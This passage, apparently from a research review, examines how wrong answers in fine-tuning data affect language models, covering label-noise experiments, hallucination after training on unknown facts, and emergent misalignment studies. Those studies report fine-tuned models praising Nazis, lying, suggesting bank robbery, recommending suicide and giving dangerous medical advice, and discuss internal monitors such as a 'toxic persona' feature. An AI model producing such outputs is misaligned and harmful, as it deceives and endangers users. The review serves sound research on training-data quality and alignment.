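The noise rate is a poor basis for choosing between human and model annotators, because consistent errors can do more harm than random ones. Suppose people mislabel 25% of a set of four-option questions at random, while a model mislabels 10%, always in the same way. With 25% random errors, the correct answer is still by far the most common label, so a model trained on enough of the human labels could answer nearly every question correctly with greedy decoding. A model trained on the model-generated labels would still get the 10% wrong.

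It is fairer to compare the error rates after aggregation, which were 18.5% for the crowd and 16.4% for GPT-4 in the experiment by He and colleagues. GPT-4 was slightly better even by this standard. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, which strengthens the case for using them to sort text into categories. The case is less clear for written responses, because voting can't determine which paragraph is best, and accuracy figures don't capture shared habits such as heavy formatting or summarising an unread page.

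Errors that repeat are also harder to notice, because more data makes them look like real findings. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes such an error in test data for model judges, which had to tell true answers from false ones written by models. A setting limited one model's responses to five tokens, which cut its false answers in Turkish to a few words. One judge was right 64% of the time in Turkish, compared with 96% in English. The gap appeared with 50 examples and persisted with 500, and replacing the model that wrote the answers seemed to confirm another explanation for it. The gap disappeared when Ballı corrected the setting.

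Reading the answers revealed the fault, which no statistical check had found. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw examples from each generation condition before calculating anything. For an instruction dataset, the equivalent is to read a few examples from every template, prompt and model version, which would also have exposed the empty responses in P3.

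## Experiments that measure task accuracy after adding wrong answers

To measure how wrong answers affect a model, which an audit of the dataset can't do, researchers start with data they trust, replace a known share of the answers with wrong ones, and train a copy of the model on each version. They then test every copy on the same clean questions. The copies differ only in the corruption and in chance effects such as the order of the examples, so any gap in accuracy too large for chance must come from the wrong answers. The weakness of this design is that the results depend heavily on which errors the researchers choose.

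### Three models and three tasks

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* applied the design to GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. The researchers trained the models to judge whether a Yelp review was positive or negative, to answer questions about a passage, and to translate English into French, using 10,000 to 20,000 examples per task. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples by replacing the answer, putting typing errors into about 10% of the words in the input, or putting grammar errors into about 15% of them. The replacement answers were obviously wrong; for example, the French for "Swimming at night is dangerous" became a sentence about the strawberry season.

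The scores below are accuracy for reviews, F1 for questions, and BLEU for translation, all out of 100. BLEU measures how many short word sequences match a reference translation.

| Task and model | Clean data | 20% wrong answers | 30% wrong answers | 40% wrong answers | 40% with typing errors | 40% with grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
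| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
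| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

With 40% of the review labels flipped, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and Llama-2's fell from 94.1% to 85.1%. In translation, Llama-2 lost less than two points. One likely reason is that a model can learn a consistent error from flipped review labels but not from unrelated French sentences.

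In several rows, accuracy does not fall steadily as wrong labels are added. Llama-2 judged reviews better with 30% wrong labels than with none, and on questions it scored 52.2 with 30% wrong labels but 73.9 with 40%. The extra errors are unlikely to have helped. The researchers retrained Llama-2 on reviews with 40% flipped labels using three other random seeds, which set the order of the examples and other chance elements of training. The three models scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Training on such data could therefore do no harm or ruin the model, and a developer can't tell from a single run which noise rate is safe.

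Accuracy also depends on which examples are corrupted. GPT-2's 75.5% in the table comes from flipping the labels of examples selected for their influence on the model. Flipping 40% of the labels at random left its accuracy at 82.3%.

The researchers also compared the models' internal representations. Wrong answers mainly changed the representations in the later layers, which hold most of the information about the task, and barely changed the attention patterns. Representations shifted even for test examples where the model's prediction stayed the same, so accuracy may not capture the whole effect.

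These models are small or old (GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Llama-2 from 2023), and each copy learned a single narrow task. The contrast between wrong answers and misspelled inputs is large enough to trust, but the exact drops in accuracy probably don't carry over to current models that developers tune on thousands of tasks at once.

### Faults in the instruction and faults in the response

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) also found that damaged inputs did little harm, this time in instruction tuning with models of up to 72 billion parameters. They took 122,806 demonstrations from three datasets and damaged the instructions in 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them, leaving the responses intact. They removed words such as "the" and "of" from some instructions. In others they shuffled, deleted, replaced or misspelled a quarter of the words, or inserted new ones.

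Llama-3.1 70B scored 78.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, after training on intact instructions, and 78.6% after training on data in which every instruction was damaged. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 82.3% and 82.0% respectively. When MMLU's instructions were damaged too, the model trained on damaged instructions scored 72.8%, compared with 71.4% for the model trained on intact ones.

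However, instruction tuning of any kind has little effect on scores on these benchmarks. Qwen-2.5 7B scored 74.3% on MMLU before tuning, after tuning on intact instructions, and after tuning on damaged ones. If good demonstrations can't raise a score, that score is unlikely to show much harm from bad ones. Alajrami and colleagues also left any accompanying text intact, such as the paragraph to summarise, so the model could often work out the task from that text.

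Faults in the instruction and faults in the response have different effects because the loss includes only response tokens. The model reads the instruction but isn't trained to reproduce its faults. If a demonstration pairs the question "How mnay paracetmol tablets can an adult take in a day?" with the answer "Eight", training makes "Eight" more likely after a misspelled question, which is useful because users misspell words too. If the answer is "Eighty", training makes that wrong answer more likely.

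A fault in the instruction matters if it removes or changes something the response depends on. If "adult" becomes "child", the answer "Eight" becomes wrong. P3's truncated instructions are another example. Very heavy corruption also does harm. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a model fine-tuned on inputs with a corruption rate of 50% kept 99.7% accuracy on clean inputs, but at a rate of 90% it kept only 60.0%.

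### Wrong answers in reasoning tasks

Reinforcement learning may repair the damage from SFT on wrong answers. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this on GSM8K with OLMo-2-1B. To make the errors realistic, they collected 601 wrong model-written solutions and sorted them into six types, such as multiplying instead of dividing or forgetting a step. A program then inserted errors of these types into correct solutions, usually carrying the wrong number through to the final answer. They built 361 versions of the training set by varying the type, position and share of errors.

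With SFT alone, the model solved 43.6% of test problems after training on clean solutions, but an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption, and each level's average was within half a point of the clean baseline.

Without the SFT stage, reinforcement learning reached only 35.0%. When the SFT stage used just eight three-line demonstrations with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, the final score was 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when it used the clean solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model how to lay out an answer and that reinforcement learning taught it to reason.

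Misra and colleagues' results are strong evidence that later training can remove a fault, but only where a program can check the answers. The reinforcement learning stage used the full, uncorrupted dataset, so it rewarded only correct answers. Most requests for advice have no answer key, and the study tested only one small model on one kind of problem.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, put the errors into the answer key itself. Their training method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not SFT. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives an attempt a reward $r$ of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Yang and colleagues used GRPO, the same algorithm as Misra and colleagues, which compares each attempt $k$ with the others in its group:

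$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_k$ likelier and those with a negative $A_k$ less likely. (A tiny constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.)

Suppose the correct answer is 12, the label is 18, and the model makes eight attempts. If none of them gives 18, every reward and every $A_k$ is 0, so the wrong label has no effect beyond wasting the attempts. Yang and colleagues call such a label inactive. The label is active if, for example, two attempts give 18. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two attempts that gave 18 get an $A_k$ of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, including any that correctly gave 12.

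SFT has no inactive labels, because the model has to imitate whatever the demonstration contains.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems with different shares of wrong labels. The wrong labels were either inactive (strings the model was unlikely to produce) or active (the model's own wrong answers). Scores are averages over six maths benchmarks, and the model scored 24.8 before training.

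| Share of labels that are wrong | Inactive labels | Active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With half the labels wrong, the model's accuracy still improved by more than ten points. It fell below its starting level only when 90% of the labels were active. At 10%, a level most developers would hope for, active labels lowered accuracy by about six points more than inactive ones did. As in SFT, correct answers to mislabelled problems became more common early in training, and accuracy on those problems fell behind only later.

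### Realistic errors

The active labels did more harm because they were mistakes the model was already likely to make. Most corruption studies instead use randomly chosen errors unrelated to the question.

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of random and realistic label errors in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*. When they gave random wrong labels to 70% of a set of English news articles on four topics, BERT's accuracy dropped by only about 10%. They then trained it on news in Hausa, a West African language, using rules to assign the labels. One rule assigned "Africa" to texts that matched a list of African countries and capitals. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels.

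The English result fits the theory because 70% is below the 75% limit for uniform errors over four options. That limit doesn't apply to the rule for "Africa", because a health story that mentions Kenya could get the same wrong label every time.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the losses on correct and wrong labels when they stopped training. With random errors, the wrong labels had clearly higher losses, so BERT had not yet learned them. With errors from the rules, the losses on correct and wrong labels overlapped much more, and BERT was learning both at similar rates. The models in *NoiseBench* behaved the same way.

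The comparison isn't quite fair, because there were 108,000 English training articles and only 2,045 in Hausa. Part of the 35% could come from the small dataset or the language. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) avoids this problem by putting both kinds of error into the same 2,818 examples. When 20% of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell by 3.4 points with random errors and by 7.4 points with errors that swapped a label for one easily confused with it. Each figure comes from a single run, but a much simpler classifier based on word counts, trained with three seeds, also lost more accuracy from the confusable errors (10.1 points, against 6.9 for random errors).

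Injected errors that depend only on the correct label, and not on the particular text, are milder than many real ones. A model may therefore tolerate far fewer errors from a faulty template or a tired annotator than it does random errors. But injected noise can also exaggerate the harm, because it can make the whole answer wrong, while a careless translator usually gets most of the sentence right.

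Tolerance for wrong answers also depends on how much the model has left to learn. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a large drop in GPT-4o's performance after fine-tuning on data with only 10% incorrect answers. GPT-4o gave near-perfect answers in the tested domains before fine-tuning, so more training could hardly improve it and could easily do harm. Llama-2, by contrast, scored 1.1% on reviews before fine-tuning, so even flawed data could teach it the task. The drop for GPT-4o is measured against the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning itself may account for some of it.

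### True answers that the model did not know

Training on an entirely correct demonstration can still make a model less accurate. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S could already recall. They asked each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as "unknown" if the correct answer never appeared, "highly known" if the most likely answer was correct with every prompt, and "maybe known" if it was correct with only some prompts.

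They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different kinds of facts, and tested it on other facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and fell with further training. The table compares peak accuracy with accuracy after 50 epochs.

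| Facts in the training data | All test questions, at peak | All test questions, after 50 epochs | Highly known test questions, at peak | Highly known test questions, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Every answer in the training data was true, but after 50 epochs of fine-tuning on unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions that it had previously answered correctly with every prompt. Fine-tuning on "maybe known" facts gave higher overall accuracy than fine-tuning on the facts the model had recalled most reliably.

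Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to their results:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the whole dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 8.3 × 0.5, or 4.2 points. In the experiment with such a dataset, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

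The researchers attribute this to the model learning a bad habit. Suppose a model has never seen the maximum dose of some rare drug, and a demonstration correctly gives it as six tablets. The model can't connect the answer to anything it knows, so all it can apply to other questions is the habit of stating a number confidently. Consistent with this explanation, training on unknown facts about where places are also lowered accuracy on questions about who founded a company.

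Dropping the unknown facts from the training data removed most of the harm without reducing accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model was then right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, and longer training no longer lowered that figure. However, it answered fewer than 60% of all the questions.

Their study covered one model and short factual answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy on facts the model already knew peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable. Fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca demonstrations produced a smaller drop of 7.4 points from the peak.

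Kaplan and colleagues dispute that accuracy falls because the model learns to answer without knowledge. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with names resembling real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If learning to answer without knowledge were the cause, both kinds of name should do similar harm. But with a million invented facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes by at most four. They conclude that new facts overwrite existing ones that the model represents in a similar way.

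The experiment makes it hard to explain the forgetting by a habit of guessing alone. It doesn't rule out such a habit, because it tested only questions that the model could answer before training, and the habit would matter most on questions that the model couldn't answer. A model might also learn to guess about strange codes but not about real cities.

The harm from unknown facts also depends on how they are grouped. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people and taught a model their birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities. If all the training facts of one type were new, for example every university, even a few did marked harm. The same number did less harm if the training data also included universities the model already knew. A developer who adds a few demonstrations about a wholly new product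 line may therefore do more damage than the size of the addition suggests.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used real instruction data instead of short answers. The data consisted of 3,468 English demonstrations that volunteers and other contributors had written for the OASST1 dataset. The researchers split each response into separate claims and questioned Qwen 3 4B about those that required knowledge. The model failed to recall about a fifth of these claims consistently. The researchers then varied the share of known claims in otherwise matched training sets and asked the resulting models for 500 short biographies.

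| Known claims in training data | Claims in biographies that evidence supported | Total supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training only on known claims made the biographies more reliable, but the model refused far more often and stated fewer true facts in total. Reducing the share of known claims from half to none barely changed reliability. The result is also less clear evidence about true answers than Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, because nobody checked whether the contributors' claims were true. A model usually fails to recall a false claim, so the "unknown" group probably contained ordinary errors too.

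## Experiments in which wrong answers change a model's wider behaviour

A model trained on wrong answers about car repairs may get worse at questions about cars, but it may also start recommending crimes to people who ask about something else. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave that name to broad harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after training on narrow faulty data. Accuracy on the trained task doesn't reveal this behaviour, so researchers still train on a corrupted dataset but test the model on unrelated questions.

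### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 demonstrations in which a user asks for Python code and the response contains an unrequested security flaw that it doesn't mention. On questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

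Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned to answer the same requests with secure code and stayed well behaved. The other learned the same insecure code, but the users in its training data explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class, and this model also passed the standard test. Its response tokens in the loss were identical to those of the original insecure-code model, so the harm in the original must have come from the mismatch between request and response. Betley and colleagues suggest that insecure code is evidence of bad intent only when nobody asked for it.

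The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting results. The figure was 6% on the 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so with both random seeds.

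### Bad advice in eight subjects

Insecure code is an unusual kind of error. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested more familiar kinds of wrong answers. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions for each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o then wrote three answers to each question, one correct, one with an obvious error and one with a subtle error.

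In one example, a user asks about nosebleeds after using a sauna. The correct answer recommends a saline spray and a visit to a doctor. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna so that the body gets used to it. The subtly wrong answer recommends a daily low-dose aspirin beforehand to thin the blood, which sounds medical but would make the bleeding worse.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each dataset and asked it 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and grades of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned. Asking for more power didn't count unless the answer endorsed harmful ways of getting or using it. If an answer was garbled, off-topic, absurd or a refusal, the researchers sampled another one. They also read high-scoring answers from each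 model they called misaligned, to confirm that most were malicious.

All the wrong-advice datasets produced misalignment, and the correct-advice datasets did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting "Rob a bank", a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The wrong-advice datasets had a stronger effect than insecure code, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how they generated the data.

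Subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the researchers replaced. Even so, the result is a problem for data checking, because a hurried reviewer would be much more likely to approve the aspirin advice than the extra sauna.

The test also overlaps more with some training subjects than others. Ten of the 44 questions concern health and six concern dangerous activities, so a model trained on bad health advice could score badly partly because it gives more of the same advice, though this wouldn't explain the bank robbery.

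The wrong answers came from a model instructed to be wrong, so the fine-tuned model might have picked up traces of those instructions from the text. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues therefore trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model learned only from scores on its own attempts, with no wrong text to imitate, and it still became misaligned in several subjects.

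### How many wrong answers it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only at 75% for code. They warn that 25% isn't a safe limit, because deliberate poisoning of training data can work with far smaller shares.

The number of wrong answers matters less than how many correct ones accompany them. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 of Wang and colleagues' wrong answers about careers, and about 45% of its test answers were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of them (295 examples) produced a slightly higher rate. In Wang and colleagues' health mixture with 25% wrong answers, 1,500 wrong answers had a mild effect because 4,500 correct answers counteracted them. The two studies used different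 models and tests, so this comparison is rough.

The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping before it appeared would have kept at least 90% of the trained skill. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and subject and found none that improved general behaviour without raising the training loss. Both results can hold, because a model may have nearly all of a skill while its loss is still falling.

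### The persona account

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks this activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Their autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. They found the features that had become more active after training on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's answers changed.

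The feature with the largest effect was most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, because web text contains many. Wrong answers are more likely to come from a character who gives bad advice, so fine-tuning on them strengthens that character. The model also picks up the character's other habits, because the training data does nothing to suppress them.

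A simplified calculation shows why the loss would favour this. Suppose the model's answer is a blend of a careful character and a reckless one:

$$p(y \mid x) = (1-w)\,p_{\text{careful}}(y \mid x) + w\,p_{\text{reckless}}(y \mid x)$$

The weight $w$ starts at 0.001. When asked about the daily paracetamol limit, the careful character says "eight" with probability 0.9 and "ten" with probability 0.01, while the reckless one says "eight" with probability 0.1 and "ten" with probability 0.5.

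| Answer in the demonstration | Loss at $w$ = 0.001 | Loss at $w$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Ten" (wrong) | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| "Eight" (correct) | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Each wrong demonstration pushes $w$ up and each correct one pushes it down. The average loss is lowest when $w$ is about 0.04 if 5% of the demonstrations are wrong, and about 0.27 if 25% are wrong. A real network has no single variable like $w$, and it could also learn to be reckless only about medicines.

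Wang and colleagues tested the central step directly by strengthening the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, and measuring the model's loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every wrong-advice dataset and rose on almost every correct one. This is good evidence that strengthening the feature helps the model fit wrong answers, but not that it is the only way to do so. Wang and colleagues also say they have a limited understanding of how particular features produce particular behaviours.

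### An early warning, with gaps

The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring the feature during training. Among the models they studied, a rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest.

The feature's rise at 5% may reflect a change that the standard questions missed. Models trained on the code mixtures didn't fail the behaviour test until 75%, but Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on data with just 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string. Nobody has run both measurements on the same models, so the rise could still be a false alarm.

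Other internal signals have worked less well. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues used persona vectors in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). These are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. The vectors could distinguish datasets of false statements from datasets of true ones, but could not show which of two false datasets would cause more misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues tested sudden turns in the direction of the weight updates in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) and found no consistent link with behaviour. A developer who used any of these signals would still have to test the model's behaviour.

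### Undoing the effect with correct answers

A small amount of correct data can reverse much of the change. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which makes 140 examples, though they report about 120. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, representing a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%.

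On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps, so the repair was less complete than those scores suggest. The model trained on secure code wrote insecure code less often afterwards than the one trained on health advice. Correct answers on another subject can suppress the general misbehaviour but leave more of the original fault in place than correct answers on the same subject.

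Rao and colleagues question how much the correctness of the answers matters. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The misaligned model recovered within about 40 safe examples and then stayed aligned even when trained on risky advice again. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the recovered model again. They also conclude that the rapid recovery largely disappears once length is controlled, but they describe that result in less detail. Their study used one main dataset and a different model, so it doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but it means that a test of correct data needs correct and incorrect answers of similar length.

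### Answers that people wrote

All the wrong answers so far came from models that had been told to be wrong. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report what happened with text that people wrote, which is much closer to ordinary annotation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten datasets, some faulty and some sound:

| Source | Faulty version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Functions from public code | 6,000 with security flaws | 6,000 secure |
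| Public answers to maths questions | 5,039 of low quality | 3,516 of high quality |
| Public questions and answers on many subjects | 1,876 with missing context or banned content | 6,000 ordinary ones |
| Four other maths and programming datasets | None | 5,000 or 6,000 each |

Some of the resulting models had moderate to high misalignment scores, including some trained on sound data. Models trained on faulty datasets scored only slightly higher than those trained on the sound counterparts, and not consistently. Misaligned answers appeared together with incoherent ones, often within five to ten training steps. Among models below the researchers' limit for incoherence, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset. Activation of the toxic persona feature also stayed fairly low.

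The answers that the grader counted as misaligned were much less serious than bank robbery. For example, a model trained on ordinary Python functions advised someone with a trespassing neighbour to ask politely, put up a sign and, if that failed, urinate on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance".

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is human wording that the model would rarely produce itself. They had GPT-4o minimally edit the responses in four of the datasets, and many of the edits were barely noticeable at a glance. Models trained on the edited versions were more coherent and less misaligned. If they are right, switching from model-written to human-written demonstrations can disrupt a model's behaviour even if every answer is correct.

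This appendix is the best available evidence that ordinary human errors don't cause emergent misalignment, but it is weaker than it looks because only the maths answers closely resemble an annotator's honest mistakes. The faulty general questions had problems such as a reference to a missing graph, and GPT-4o wrote the requests that accompany the insecure functions.

Another problem is that the limit on incoherence excludes any model that becomes incoherent by step ten, before it has seen most of its wrong answers. At the study's usual batch size of 64, ten steps cover only 640 examples, while a full pass through 6,000 takes about 94 steps. Early exclusion matters because Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment tends to come late. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out true emergent misalignment from human data.

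A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training showed a separate problem. Before fine-tuning, 7% of its answers were already misaligned, and about half of these recommended suicide to users with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data or on examples of cheating in code raised the rate to as much as three times that level. Even harmless data can therefore amplify a fault that the model already has.

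### Does 10% wrong data ruin a model?

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in code, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct. It gives conflicting accounts of what happens when 10–25% of the data is wrong. According to the abstract, performance in the subject degrades dramatically but moral alignment does not. The discussion reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned outputs at those levels, while the results section describes the effects on both performance and alignment as "insignificant".

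The published tables support the results section. They give the share of answers that a model grader rated evil:

| Share of training answers that are wrong | Code, obvious errors | Finance, obvious | Finance, subtle | Law, obvious | Law, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
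| 90% | 0% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |

The corresponding table for health is a copy of the one for finance, so the health results can't be compared with Wang and colleagues' 25% threshold. Another column lists 0% alignment for models whose answers were all good or excellent, which must be a mistake.

Performance in the trained subject doesn't collapse when 10% of the training answers are wrong, either. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave poor or dangerous answers to four of 100 coding questions, and the model trained on 10% wrong code gave three. In finance, 97 of the untuned model's answers were rated good or excellent, compared with 99 after training with 10% obvious errors. But the number of excellent answers fell from 89 to 16 in finance and from 78 to 9 in law.

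Errors in the training data may explain little of that drop. The baseline, labelled "100% correct" in the graphs, is GPT-4o before any fine-tuning, and the study has no model trained only on correct answers. Fine-tuning on short, plain answers could lower a model's answers from excellent to good even if every demonstration were right.

Two of the three researchers work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and would benefit from a low tolerance for errors, though not from the researchers' advice to avoid unnecessary fine-tuning. Their measurements don't support the headline claim. The tables do support the claim that misalignment stays rare in these subjects until well over half the answers are wrong.

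### Malice compared with error

An answer can be wrong because the writer is ignorant or because the writer means harm. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5 answer Wang and colleagues' questions about health, careers and cars as an "evil assistant" with malicious intent. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on either these answers or the earlier wrong advice.

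The evil answers produced much more misalignment than the wrong advice, which left it near zero. The wrong advice lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while the evil answers barely changed them. Su and colleagues conclude that models become misaligned mainly by learning a character, and that isolated errors matter less.

The direction of this result is believable and fits the persona account. It is less surprising than the earlier findings, because the training answers openly displayed the malice that the test measured. The near-zero figure for wrong advice is harder to accept as a general result, because Paulo and colleagues trained models of the same two families and sizes on wrong advice from the same collection, and every model they tested became misaligned. Different scoring probably explains much of the conflict. Su and colleagues counted only clear intent to harm or control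 people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and excluded answers that were merely incorrect. Paulo and colleagues used a general scale from 0 to 9, on which dangerous advice could score badly without any sign of malice.

### Harmless answers that the model rates as false

Bad medical advice is both wrong and harmful. To separate wrongness from harm, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used harmless wrong answers about school maths, trivia, cooking and sports. They had a model write incorrect answers, then rewrite them three times, making them "even wronger" each time. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the answers into five levels, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately.

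After training on the mildest maths errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most extreme errors. Models trained on correct answers gave misaligned answers at the normal rate. Scores for general ability changed little, so the misalignment wasn't simply the result of a general loss of ability.

The best predictor of misalignment was how low a probability the original model gave the wrong answers, relative to the correct ones, before it was fine-tuned on them. After fine-tuning, the models wrote wrong answers but still gave the correct option a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that this conflict causes misalignment, because the model learns to assert things that it still represents as false.

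The researchers tested this idea with false versions of 12 news events. In one dataset, the answers came from a model told to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. In the other, they came from a model given a full description of a world in which the false version had happened. Training on the first kind of data caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Ordinary safety filters flagged at most 2.2% of either kind, although they caught most of the openly harmful advice used for comparison.

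If this explanation is right, using harmless training data gives little protection, and a developer can't find the risk by searching for dangerous content. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also suggest that a true update could have the same effect if it contradicts what the model learned earlier, but their experiment used only false updates and so didn't test this.

### Correct data can hide the problem

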